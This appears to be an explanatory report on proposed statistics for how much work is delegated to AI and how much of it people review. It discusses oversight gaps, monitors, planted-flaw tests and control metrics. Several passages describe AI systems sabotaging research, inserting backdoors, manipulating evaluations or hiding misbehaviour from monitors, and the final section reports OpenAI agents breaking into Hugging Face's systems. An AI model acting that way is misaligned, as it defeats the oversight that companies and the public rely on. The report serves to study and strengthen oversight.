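# Proposals for reporting how much work is delegated to AI and how much of it people review

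## What would statistics on delegated AI work and its human review show?

Statistics on delegated AI work and its human review would show how much work goes to AI, how much of it people review and how thoroughly, and which mistakes get through. Companies now delegate a large share of some kinds of work to AI systems. An employee describes a task, an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can edit files, run code and use other software by itself) carries it out, and the company uses the result. People may check that result line by line, glance at it, or never open it. Few organisations publish figures on this, but researchers and some companies that build AI models have proposed that more should.

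Most of the numbers come from software, because programmers already keep a record of every change. A programmer or an agent proposes a change in a "pull request", reviewers comment on it, a person or an automated system approves it, and the change "merges" into the codebase, the code that the company maintains and runs.

### What the announced shares leave open

Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (April 2026) describes 75% of the company's new code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% in autumn 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the AI-written share of the code the company was merging in May 2026 at more than 80%, up from the low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in April that the share at his company was roughly 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*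 (2026).

The three numbers probably do not measure the same thing. The Next Web pointed out that Brockman's figure could mean either that AI writes 80% of the lines OpenAI commits to its codebase, or that AI plays some part, perhaps only an autocompleted phrase, in 80% of the coding work. His remark that it is hard to know what percentage AI does not write fits the second reading better. Anthropic's share also depends on what counts as code. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported over 90% for the same company with scripts and experimental code included.

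These shares also don't measure how closely anyone read the code. An engineer can approve a change after an hour of study or after ten seconds, and Google's announcement doesn't say how long reviews typically took. Brockman added that a human remains responsible for all the code OpenAI merges, according to *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026), a summary of the talk in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. That rule concerns accountability, and a person can be responsible for code they have never read.

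### Delegation, review and missed errors

Delegated AI work is work, such as code, analyses or decisions, that an AI system produces and a person or organisation then uses. Human review is a person's examination of that work, before or after its use. Review coverage is the share of delegated AI work that received a stated kind of human review. A report could count the work delegated, the reviews performed and the errors that reviewers missed, though each count has its own difficulties.

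The main difficulty in measuring delegated work is choosing a unit. Lines of code are easy to count, but counting them favours volume over value. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The companies' disclosures of September 2026 use other units, and none of these measures can be converted into another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts time, and reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. Anthropic's measure, reported in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which it puts at 26%.

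Review is harder to count because the word can mean anything from reading every line to checking that the code runs. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, in which 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. But 58% said they understand the intent of the code and not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. The survey reached 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The pattern is still believable, and Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the March 2026 announcement of an automated reviewer, also says that many changes get "skims rather than deep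 reads".

The reviewer may also be an AI. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code that those same agents wrote. *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic launched a service whose agents review pull requests, fix problems and approve changes. The service came with a warning that it may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. A change can now be "reviewed and approved" without any person having seen it, so a usable report has to separate review by people from review by AI.

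Even a count of changes approved by a person needs a definition of approval. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a classifier to decide whether a change needs approval from zero, one or two people, and some parts of the code always require a person. According to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, and that human can be the author. If the author is the person who told the agent what to write, one company might count the change as reviewed and another as unreviewed.

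Errors that slip past review come closest to measuring outcomes. Software teams call them escaped defects, and a rough proxy is the number of reverts, in which a team undoes a change after merging it. Wang reports that from June to September 2026 merged pull requests in the Claude Code codebase more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. That is encouraging, but the total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the revert share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before. Reverts also include only the mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo.

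### The oversight gap

Suppose a company did publish all three counts. A reader would still want to know whether the amount of review was enough. The most developed vocabulary for that question comes from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper on the use of AI to carry out parts of the research that produces new AI systems. They say that someone has oversight of this research to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for instance by checking AI outputs for errors. They then define:

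oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs, which rises with the volume of output, its error rate and the stakes. Oversight achieved is how much oversight the work gets. Oversight capacity is the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools available for oversight. The paper distinguishes capacity from oversight achieved because a company with plenty of capable reviewers may still skip review to save money or time, or through negligence.

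Review capacity can also decline without anyone leaving. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. This was arguably true of large software projects before AI. Still, a headcount of reviewers would not show whether the same people had come to know less about what they review.

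Automation widens the gap most plainly because agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour than people do, and each may need checking. According to Wang, daily changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. The number of people able to read them cannot have grown twelvefold in four months. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

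Automated tools can narrow the gap by doing some of the overseeing. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. Human engineers had missed those bugs. The tool would have missed the other two thirds as well, so the result supports adding automated review more than it supports removing human review.

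Review coverage and the oversight gap can therefore move independently. Coverage could fall while the gap shrinks, if automated checks improve fast enough and people focus on the changes that matter. Wang argues along these lines, calling "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong with a change and which check should catch it. The argument is good for ordinary bugs, but weaker for the other purpose of code review that Wang's post names, building the team's shared understanding of the code, because automated checks don't teach anyone about the system.

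The gap has no natural unit, and people disagree about how much oversight is worthwhile. Chan and colleagues therefore look at changes in the demand for oversight rather than its absolute level. Of the metrics they propose, the proportion of AI outputs with defects, broken down by how much oversight each output received, tracks the gap most directly. If defects become more common while the level of review stays the same, the work needs more oversight than it used to. They warn that companies may define review differently, from a "quick glance" to a "detailed audit", and that existing checks may catch human errors better than AI ones.

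### Why a report needs counts, percentages and a definition

At a hypothetical firm, AI systems produce 1,000 outputs in one month and staff review 900 of them. A year later, the systems produce 10,000 outputs a month and staff review 4,000.

| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Outputs reviewed by a person | 900 | 4,000 |
| Review coverage | 90% | 40% |
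| Unreviewed outputs | 100 | 6,000 |

The firm could truthfully say that the number of human reviews has more than quadrupled, and a critic could truthfully say that the share of outputs reviewed has fallen from 90% to 40%, or that sixty times as many outputs now go out unreviewed. Reporting only the percentage would also hide growth in unreviewed work. If the firm had kept reviewing 90% of outputs, it would have needed 9,000 reviews a month, and its unreviewed outputs would still have grown from 100 to 1,000 a month.

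If the reviewers spent 900 hours on the first month's 900 outputs, each output got an hour. If the firm hired nobody and spread the same 900 hours over 4,000 outputs, each would get thirteen and a half minutes. Both months' outputs would go into the table as "reviewed". In Kerner's report of the LeadDev survey, 67% of respondents said that pull requests have grown, so the thirteen and a half minutes may also have to cover more code than the hour did. Without a definition of review, and preferably a figure for the time spent, even the 40% makes the firm's review look more thorough than it is.

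The effect on errors depends on assumptions. Suppose one output in 50 contains a serious error, errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed work, and reviewers catch four in five of the errors they see. In the first month there are 20 errors. Reviewers see 18 and catch about 14, leaving about 6 uncaught. A year later there are 200 errors. Reviewers see 80 and catch 64, leaving 136 uncaught. If the AI's error rate halved over the year, 68 would still go uncaught. To keep the number at about 6, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 1,200.

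The assumption most open to challenge is that reviews are spread evenly. A sensible firm would have people review changes to payment systems and access controls and let trivial ones through, rather than pick its 4,000 reviews at random. If it sorts changes well, 40% coverage could be safer than 90% was. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human review. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison reported that critical changes to Claude Code still got manual review while automated review increasingly handled the outer layers. It is doubtful that firms in general sort well, since 68% of the LeadDev respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. Reporting coverage by level of risk, rather than as a single average, would let outsiders judge how well a firm sorts its changes.

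### Who could report, and what they can see

Developers have the best data on their own work. Their systems log what each agent did, who approved it and what the company later undid, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* lists many metrics that they could calculate from such records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring three things, one of which is the oversight of agents. Developers can also see some of what their customers delegate. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that, in Anthropic's analysis of its API traffic, 77% of companies' use of Claude involved automation patterns, often including the delegation of a full task. But developers generally can't see whether anyone at the customer's office then read the answer.

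A deploying firm, meaning any organisation that uses AI in its own work or services, can see that last step and learns when an error reaches a customer. Many firms are not set up to record either. Of the LeadDev respondents, 22% said their organisations track escaped defects (those found after release), 24% said they track no code review metrics, and 30% said they track how many tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for) their AI tools consume. If such firms were asked for review coverage today, many of their answers would be guesses.

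Regulators see what companies file and what their own inspectors find. They can impose one definition of review on every company and receive figures that a company would never publish. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly releasing only industry-wide totals, because figures on defects or on AI's part in major decisions could expose a company's strategy or weaknesses.

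Statistical agencies, the public bodies that run business and labour force surveys, can reach thousands of firms that no AI regulator will inspect. They can also draw a representative sample, whereas a trade survey relies on whoever answers. But their data depend on what respondents know and will admit. An agency that asked only whether staff review AI output would get a figure like LeadDev's 82%. It would also need to ask what the reviewers understood to judge how meaningful that figure was.

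## Which statistics have been proposed for AI developers?

In 2026, at least five groups of researchers published lists of statistics that AI developers could report about their own work. Chan and colleagues, who also defined the oversight gap, published the longest list, with 14 metrics. Most of these concern how far AI has taken over AI research and how fast the technology is improving. Five closely concern what companies delegate to AI and how people review it. These five are generally harder to collect and more awkward to publish than the other nine.

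### The 14 metrics

The paper sorts its metrics by data source. Experimental metrics come from tests of AI systems. A company can measure how well its models do AI research tasks, and compare models working alone against people and mixed teams. It can tell a model to sabotage research in a controlled setting and count how often the company's oversight catches the attempt, which the paper calls oversight red-teaming. It can also test how prone its models are to misbehaviour, and calculate how much less computing power it needs each year to reach the same performance.

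Survey metrics come from asking staff how much AI speeds up their work and what part it played in major decisions. Operational metrics come from records of everyday research and cover how people spend their time, which AI outputs are defective, and when AI systems try to subvert the work. Organisational metrics cover the company's researchers, its use of computing power, its spending and the permissions it gives to AI.

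The table shows how Chan and colleagues rate each metric's feasibility and its sensitivity, meaning the damage that disclosure could do to a company's secrets, its reputation or its employees' privacy. The last column shows which actors they recommend each metric to.

| Metric | Group | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Recommended to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on research tasks | Experimental | High | Low | Companies |
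| 2. AI compared with people and mixed teams | Experimental | Moderate | Low to moderate | Companies |
| 3. Oversight red-teaming | Experimental | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Nobody in particular |
| 4. Misalignment tests | Experimental | High | Low to moderate | Nobody in particular |
| 5. Computing efficiency | Experimental | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Nobody in particular |
| 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | Survey | High | Low | Companies, third parties |
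| 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | Survey | Low to moderate | High | Companies, governments, third parties |
| 8. Researcher time allocation | Operational | Moderate | Low to moderate | Companies, third parties |
| 9. Oversight effectiveness retrospectives | Operational | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Companies |
| 10. AI subversion incidents | Operational | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Companies, governments |
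| 11. Researcher headcount and performance | Organisational | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies, third parties |
| 12. Distribution of computing use | Organisational | Moderate to high | High | Companies, governments, third parties |
| 13. Computing as a share of research spending | Organisational | High | Moderate | Companies, governments |
| 14. AI permission lists | Organisational | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies |

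Chan and colleagues focus their recommendations on metrics they consider neglected. This is probably why they name no actor for misalignment tests, which several companies already publish. It is harder to explain why they also name none for oversight red-teaming, since the paper says that related tests may not reflect real production work.

Chan and colleagues name four candidate metrics for confidential reporting to governments. Third parties, such as non-profit research organisations, could estimate headcount and computing use from public sources, write time-tracking software and design the surveys. The government list omits the retrospectives on defects, even though they measure the oversight gap more directly than any other metric in the paper. A government that collected only the four candidate metrics would learn how AI takes part in major decisions and how often companies catch it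 misbehaving, but not how much ordinary AI work people had reviewed.

The feasibility ratings are rough. Chan and colleagues list the survey of high-stakes decisions among the most feasible ways for a company to start measuring oversight, but they rate its feasibility as low to moderate. They give the same rating to the defect retrospectives, which they say take the most effort.

### Permissions and decisions

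A permission list is the simplest of the five metrics on delegation and review. The company lists actions its AI systems could take, such as changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model or opening sensitive data. It states what human approval each action requires, if any, and notes significant exceptions. Companies that use agents have to make these choices anyway, so the extra work is mostly documentation. A detailed list could reveal weak points to an attacker, and Chan and colleagues suggest that a summary such as "AI systems cannot autonomously modify production code" would reveal less.

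A list of permissions gives only the rules, which may differ from practice. Managers may grant exceptions freely, and a person can satisfy a rule requiring human approval just by clicking a button. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, proposes that companies list the decisions that only people may authorise and describe every case in which an AI agent made one anyway. This would partly address the problem by comparing the rule with practice, provided that the company notices the breaches.

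The survey of high-stakes decisions would directly measure how AI is used in practice. Whenever a company launches a large training run, divides computing power among teams or deploys a model, the researchers involved would fill in a short questionnaire. They would tick whether AI generated the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, made recommendations that people adopted largely unchanged, or raised a risk that changed the outcome. They would then rate how crucial AI's role was and describe how they oversaw it. Chan and colleagues suggest adding the questionnaire to the sign-off that such decisions already need. The company would first have to define which decisions count as high-stakes.

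Respondents have a reason to play down the AI's role, because few people want to tell their employer that they approved a recommendation without scrutinising it. They may also not know how much the AI influenced them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were covertly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Someone in that position could honestly tick "AI provided analysis" without realising that the analysis had determined their choice. The survey also doesn't cover whether the decision was good.

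### Reviewers' time

Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how much effort goes into review with software that records how researchers divide their working hours, possibly using an AI system to classify what is on the screen. The categories include traditional tasks such as writing code, designing experiments and attending meetings, as well as the newer tasks of directing AI assistants, reviewing AI output and debugging AI behaviour. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent in each category and track these shares over the years. Employees may well object to software that monitors their screens, and the paper lists privacy among the problems to solve first.

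The share of time spent on review can also stay the same while each output gets less review. If a team of constant size keeps spending 20% of its hours on review while its agents triple their output, each output gets a third of the time it used to. A reader could see this only if the company also published its headcount and the volume of AI work. Screen time is also an imperfect measure of attention, because it omits time a researcher spends thinking about a result on the way home and includes time a reviewer spends scrolling through code without taking it in.

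### Defects by level of review

The oversight effectiveness retrospective would relate how AI output was reviewed to the defects found in it. A company would randomly sample AI output, such as pull requests, analyses of experimental data and logs of how an AI system monitored a training run. For each output, it would record whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped. It would also record any defects, their severity and whether someone found them during review, between review and production, or after production. The company would publish the proportion of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to discover, broken down by severity.

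Collecting this statistic is laborious. Defects in code are fairly clear, but researchers can disagree about whether a scientific analysis is wrong, and may only find out years later. Many outputs also combine human and AI work, so a company would need to label which parts the AI produced. Publishing the results would also expose evidence of the company's own mistakes.

A comparison of reviewed and unreviewed work has to use the defects that remain after review. If a company counted the errors that reviewers found and fixed, better reviewers would make reviewed work look worse. Somebody also has to look equally hard for remaining defects in both groups.

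Even then, the result is easy to misread. In a hypothetical example, a company samples 200 AI-written code changes and audits them all some months later. People had reviewed 120 of the changes, and 6 of those (5%) contain a defect. Nobody had reviewed the other 80, and 8 of those (10%) contain a defect. These rates alone don't establish that review halves the defect rate.

That conclusion assumes that the two groups were equally risky to begin with, and they probably weren't. If the company sent its riskier changes to people, the 120 would have had more defects than the 80 without review. Busy reviewers might instead pick the short, easy changes and leave the difficult ones. The published figures are the same in each case:

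| Defect rate the 120 changes would have had without review | Defects without review | Defects left after review | Share removed by review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, because the company sent riskier changes to review | 24 | 6 | 75% |
| 10%, the same as the unreviewed changes | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| 5%, because reviewers chose easier changes | 6 | 6 | 0% |

So a company could report "5% against 10%" whether its reviewers catch three-quarters of all defects or none. Sampling the 200 changes at random does not fix this, because the company still decided which of them to review. It would have to report the rates separately for each level of risk or, better, pick some changes at random for review and compare them with similar changes it did not review.

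The invented sample is also too small. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points in favour of unreviewed changes to about 13 points in favour of reviewed ones. The company would need to audit roughly 430 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 5% and 10%.

Sorting code changes by risk can strongly affect such a comparison, as Meta's figures show. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, an automated system that has reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. Engineers revert the changes RADAR reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes cause production incidents a fiftieth as often. A reader who ignored the sorting could conclude from these figures that human review makes Meta's code worse.

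Meta's RADAR handles the safe changes. A statistical model scores the risk of each change, and by default only the 5% of human-written changes with the lowest scores qualify. Some AI tools with clean safety records get a looser limit of 50%. An AI reviewer must then find that everything in the change belongs to a safe type, such as deleting unused code or updating documentation. Riskier changes go to people. Adams and colleagues conclude that this kind of automation can ease review bottlenecks without compromising safety. Their figures are good evidence that Meta sorts its changes well, but much weaker evidence about whether a person or RADAR would catch more errors in the same change.

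### Subversion incidents

Defects are mostly accidents, but Chan and colleagues also propose a separate count of incidents in which an AI system tries to subvert real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, inserting a backdoor into production code or manipulating an evaluation. For each attempt, successful or not, the company would record what the system did and when, which model and task were involved, how much autonomy the system had, and how severe the damage was or could have been. The company would also record how it detected the attempt and assess whether the system appeared to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. The main statistic would be the number of incidents and their severity.

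The field for how the company detected each attempt would show how often a person noticed something that automated monitoring had missed, which helps in judging human review. The monitoring needed to collect any of this data takes engineering effort and computing power, and publishing the data could undermine confidence in the company's products.

A low count of recorded incidents may mean that the AI systems behave well, that they hide misbehaviour successfully, or that nobody is looking. Oversight red-teaming could help estimate the true number. If tests showed that a company's monitoring catches 80% of attempts, eight recorded incidents would suggest about ten in all, while a catch rate of 20% would suggest about forty. The correction would be crude, because a model ordered to misbehave in a test may be easier to catch than one that misbehaves unprompted.

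### Testing the reviewers

Pistillo and colleagues think much of the existing reporting will soon be useless because measures of volume, such as AI's share of new code or the number of agent-workdays per human workday, have already saturated or soon will. Once AI writes more than 90% of new code, for example, that share cannot rise much further, however much more work people delegate.

They would replace those measures with tests in which a company plants flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, throughout the work of its AI agents and reports the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. To invent another example, suppose the company plants 100 flaws. The monitors flag 90, but reviewers wrongly dismiss 30 of those. Other staff happen to notice 2 of the 10 that the monitors missed. The monitors have a detection rate of 90%, but 38 of the 100 flaws get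 through.

Planted flaws avoid the two main problems of the defect retrospectives, because the company knows exactly how many flaws exist and can distribute them at random rather than rely on whatever its staff chose to review. Regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that airport screeners watch, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results somebody else already knows. Pistillo and colleagues admit that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results would probably overstate how many flaws reviewers normally catch.

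Apollo Research has run such tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has a professional interest in seeing more of them. But the gap it identifies in its report looks real, because no company has published a comparable test of the people who act on what the monitors flag. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

The same report proposes measuring speed as the total time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Reporting only the time until review began would have left out most of the delay. The measure could also reveal an overwhelmed review team. Anthropic has reported a pace of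 about 50 reviews a week, at which an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows how much faster.

### How the other lists compare

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. In the resulting report, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, propose three kinds of indicator: measures of general AI abilities, tests of AI on AI research tasks, and signs of automation inside companies. There are seven such signs:

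- how companies distribute research spending
- whom they hire and lay off
- how large and sophisticated the tasks are that they delegate to AI
- which tasks AI research involves
- how far internal models are ahead of public ones
- how fast research is progressing
- what the researchers themselves think

Toner and colleagues list human review under delegated tasks, as "the frequency of human review or intervention on various tasks". They mark this indicator as especially valuable but not as especially feasible to collect now. Unlike Chan and colleagues, they treat less frequent review as a sign that AI can do more by itself. Someone worried about the oversight gap would read the same decline as a possible warning.

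The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, built on CSET's work and proposed five categories of information that companies should share publicly. Two of them repeat CSET's measures of AI ability, and a third covers the companies' own automation of research. The fourth covers risk management and incidents, and the fifth covers the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave. IFP asks for the frequency of human review or intervention "per task type", which is a small improvement because a single average could hide a complete lack of review on one kind of work. It recommends that companies share the automation figures voluntarily, and would reserve legal duties for other matters such as risk management and incidents.

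In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) ask most directly about review coverage. They would have companies report what proportion of changes to the systems that train their most advanced models "is reviewed by a human expert", and by what methods. This proportion has a clear denominator, covers work where mistakes could carry over into future models, and counts only expert review. The researchers would also ask whether models generally work for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering. They concede that companies that admit to limited oversight may attract unwelcome attention, and that publishing only summaries would not fully solve this.

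| List | How often people review | Errors that get past review | What AI may do without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Whether and how people reviewed each sampled output | Defects by level of review; subversion incidents | Permission lists |
| Toner and colleagues | Frequency of review or intervention on various tasks | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| IFP | Frequency of review or intervention for each type of task | Incidents | Nothing specific |
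| Charnock and colleagues | Share of training-system changes that an expert reviews, and the methods | Stress tests of safeguards | Prohibited uses |
| Pistillo and colleagues | Share of monitor flags that AI resolves without a person | Planted flaws that monitors and people miss | Decisions reserved for people, and any breaches |

The lists proposed by Chan and colleagues, CSET and IFP all include staffing, the use of money or computing power, and researchers' impressions. CSET and IFP also include the gap between internal and public models. Only Chan and colleagues propose tracking reviewers' time and the defects in ordinary work.

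This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had worked separately. IFP says it built on CSET's findings, Charnock and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues throughout, and Helen Toner of CSET took part in the workshop that informed Chan and colleagues' paper. A fairly small circle of researchers has been refining a shared set of ideas. That may be an efficient way to write a standard, but it makes the groups more likely to omit the same things.

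Another common weakness is delay. Chan and colleagues admit that many of their metrics show automation only after it has happened, and CSET says that signs from inside companies may also trail events. The metrics may also not change in proportion to the pace of research. AI could do nearly all the work for years while people remain a bottleneck at one step, such as choosing what to investigate. Automating that step might then speed up research dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

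Averages can hide areas of work in which people have little involvement. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose that companies report an automation level for each type of task, using Epoch AI's scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Companies would also flag any line of research in which AI leads every task, since people could be closely involved in most of a company's work but barely involved in one project.

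### Whether reviewers understood what they approved

None of the five lists includes a direct measure of whether reviewers understood the work. A company could report who reviewed a change, for how long and whether it later failed, and outsiders still wouldn't know whether the reviewer could have explained what the change did. All five also omit whether the reviewer was the person who had instructed the agent.

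In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make the same complaint about the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. They consider the closest substitute to be the rate at which people intervene in an agent's work. But this rate counts an intervention whether the researcher read the code and spotted a mistake or stepped in only because the program crashed.

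The closest proposed substitute is another test from Pistillo and colleagues, in which a company plants flawed AI proposals for major decisions and counts how many its staff override. It would be alarming if staff overrode few of them, but a high count would be less conclusive because a reviewer can recognise a familiar kind of error without knowing how the rest of the system works.

Understanding could decline while every other figure holds steady. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), who found that using AI to work with an unfamiliar programming library impaired developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. Bodkin and colleagues also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

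Bodkin and colleagues measured the number of human review comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects. The number fell as the volume of code grew, and it was far lower for changes from automated accounts. Outsiders can calculate this without a company's help, but only for projects whose review discussions are public. It is a weak proxy for human review, because a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may leave no comment. For AI companies, Bodkin and colleagues propose asking the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it to independent auditors without help from AI.

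## What have OpenAI and Anthropic published about their own work?

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published a report on how much of its own research AI systems carry out, and Anthropic published a similar report on 17 September. Both describe delegation in some detail. Anthropic also gives figures on how it monitors its agents, but neither company gives its review coverage, the share of AI work that a person examined. Both borrowed from a scheme that the research group Epoch AI published in June, which describes AI research as a list of tasks.

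### Epoch AI's tasks and automation levels

Economists usually track automation by breaking jobs into tasks and asking which of them a machine can do. The standard US database for this, O\*NET, describes about 1,000 occupations, but its entries are too broad to be much use for AI research. The first task it lists for a computer research scientist is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers almost the whole job. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a more detailed list of tasks for frontier AI companies.

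The list has over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Each category has subcategories. "Run", for instance, covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large computing clusters working, and keeping customer-facing models online. Epoch AI split a task in two where it thought AI might take over one part well before the other.

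Epoch AI then rated how far current AI systems automate each task, on this scale:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1. Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2. Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| 3. Collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
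| 4. Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
| 5. Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The scale measures automation and includes human review only as part of each level's description. Epoch AI defines level 4 as having a person approve the output, so a high rating doesn't show whether the approval was careful. Levels 4 and 5 can also be hard to distinguish. If an agent completes a task and an employee approves the result without opening it, a rater could defend level 4, because somebody approved it, or level 5, because nobody was really involved.

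Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. It also warns that AI systems may not do research the way people do. They might never need to write a memo summarising their findings, for example, and might make progress in ways that no list of human tasks includes. A company could then keep reporting its automation level for a list that covered less and less of its research.

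### OpenAI's agent-workdays

The best-known number in OpenAI's report is 3.1, the number of agent-workdays its research organisation used per human workday in mid-August. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure into 24.8 hours of running time per eight-hour human day, added up over all agents, including those that other agents start. If every researcher kept one agent running around the clock, the total would be about the same, at 24 hours per human day.

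Running time is a poor measure of how much work people have delegated. If a new model did the same tasks in half the time, the figure would drop to about 1.6, even though the researchers had delegated just as much. Running time does give a rough idea of the load on reviewers. A researcher who spent half of each day reviewing would have just under ten minutes for every hour an agent ran.

Use also varied widely around the average. At the start of the year the median researcher used agents only modestly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who maintain its infrastructure. OpenAI doesn't report whether the heaviest users check their agents' work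 as closely as the median user does, which would be useful to know because they have perhaps twelve times as much of it.

OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to sort the text that its agents produced. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring of training runs also grew notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text. That is some evidence that people still set the direction, as OpenAI says they do, but volume of text is a bad proxy for influence. A recommendation to abandon one training run for another may take a paragraph, while the code for either run takes thousands of lines.

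As more modest evidence, OpenAI reports that its researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and that one team stopped holding office hours because attendance fell. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where researchers now ask these questions instead. This evidence doesn't depend on a classifier, unlike the sorting of agent text.

### Successful tasks and human interventions

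OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them between January and July. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose across the groups, though OpenAI charts them without stating the percentages in its text. In the last six months of data, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

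OpenAI included only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, and left out data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. These precautions are reasonable, but they tilt the sample towards work that is easy to check. It is much easier to establish whether a program runs than whether an agent has interpreted an ambiguous experiment correctly, and a human reader would probably be more valuable in the second case.

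As Bodkin and colleagues noted, a researcher can intervene without having read the code. A researcher can also read everything an agent wrote, find it correct, and not intervene. So OpenAI's finding doesn't show that people reviewed more than half of these tasks or that the rest went unreviewed.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often for a year, and treats this as evidence that Claude's code works. The decline probably does largely reflect working code, but staff would also intervene less if they had stopped watching Claude.

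### What happened when OpenAI restricted its own research

OpenAI's report includes an unusual record of a slowdown. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it added restrictions on its Astra model because of early evidence about the model's hacking abilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. Computing allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

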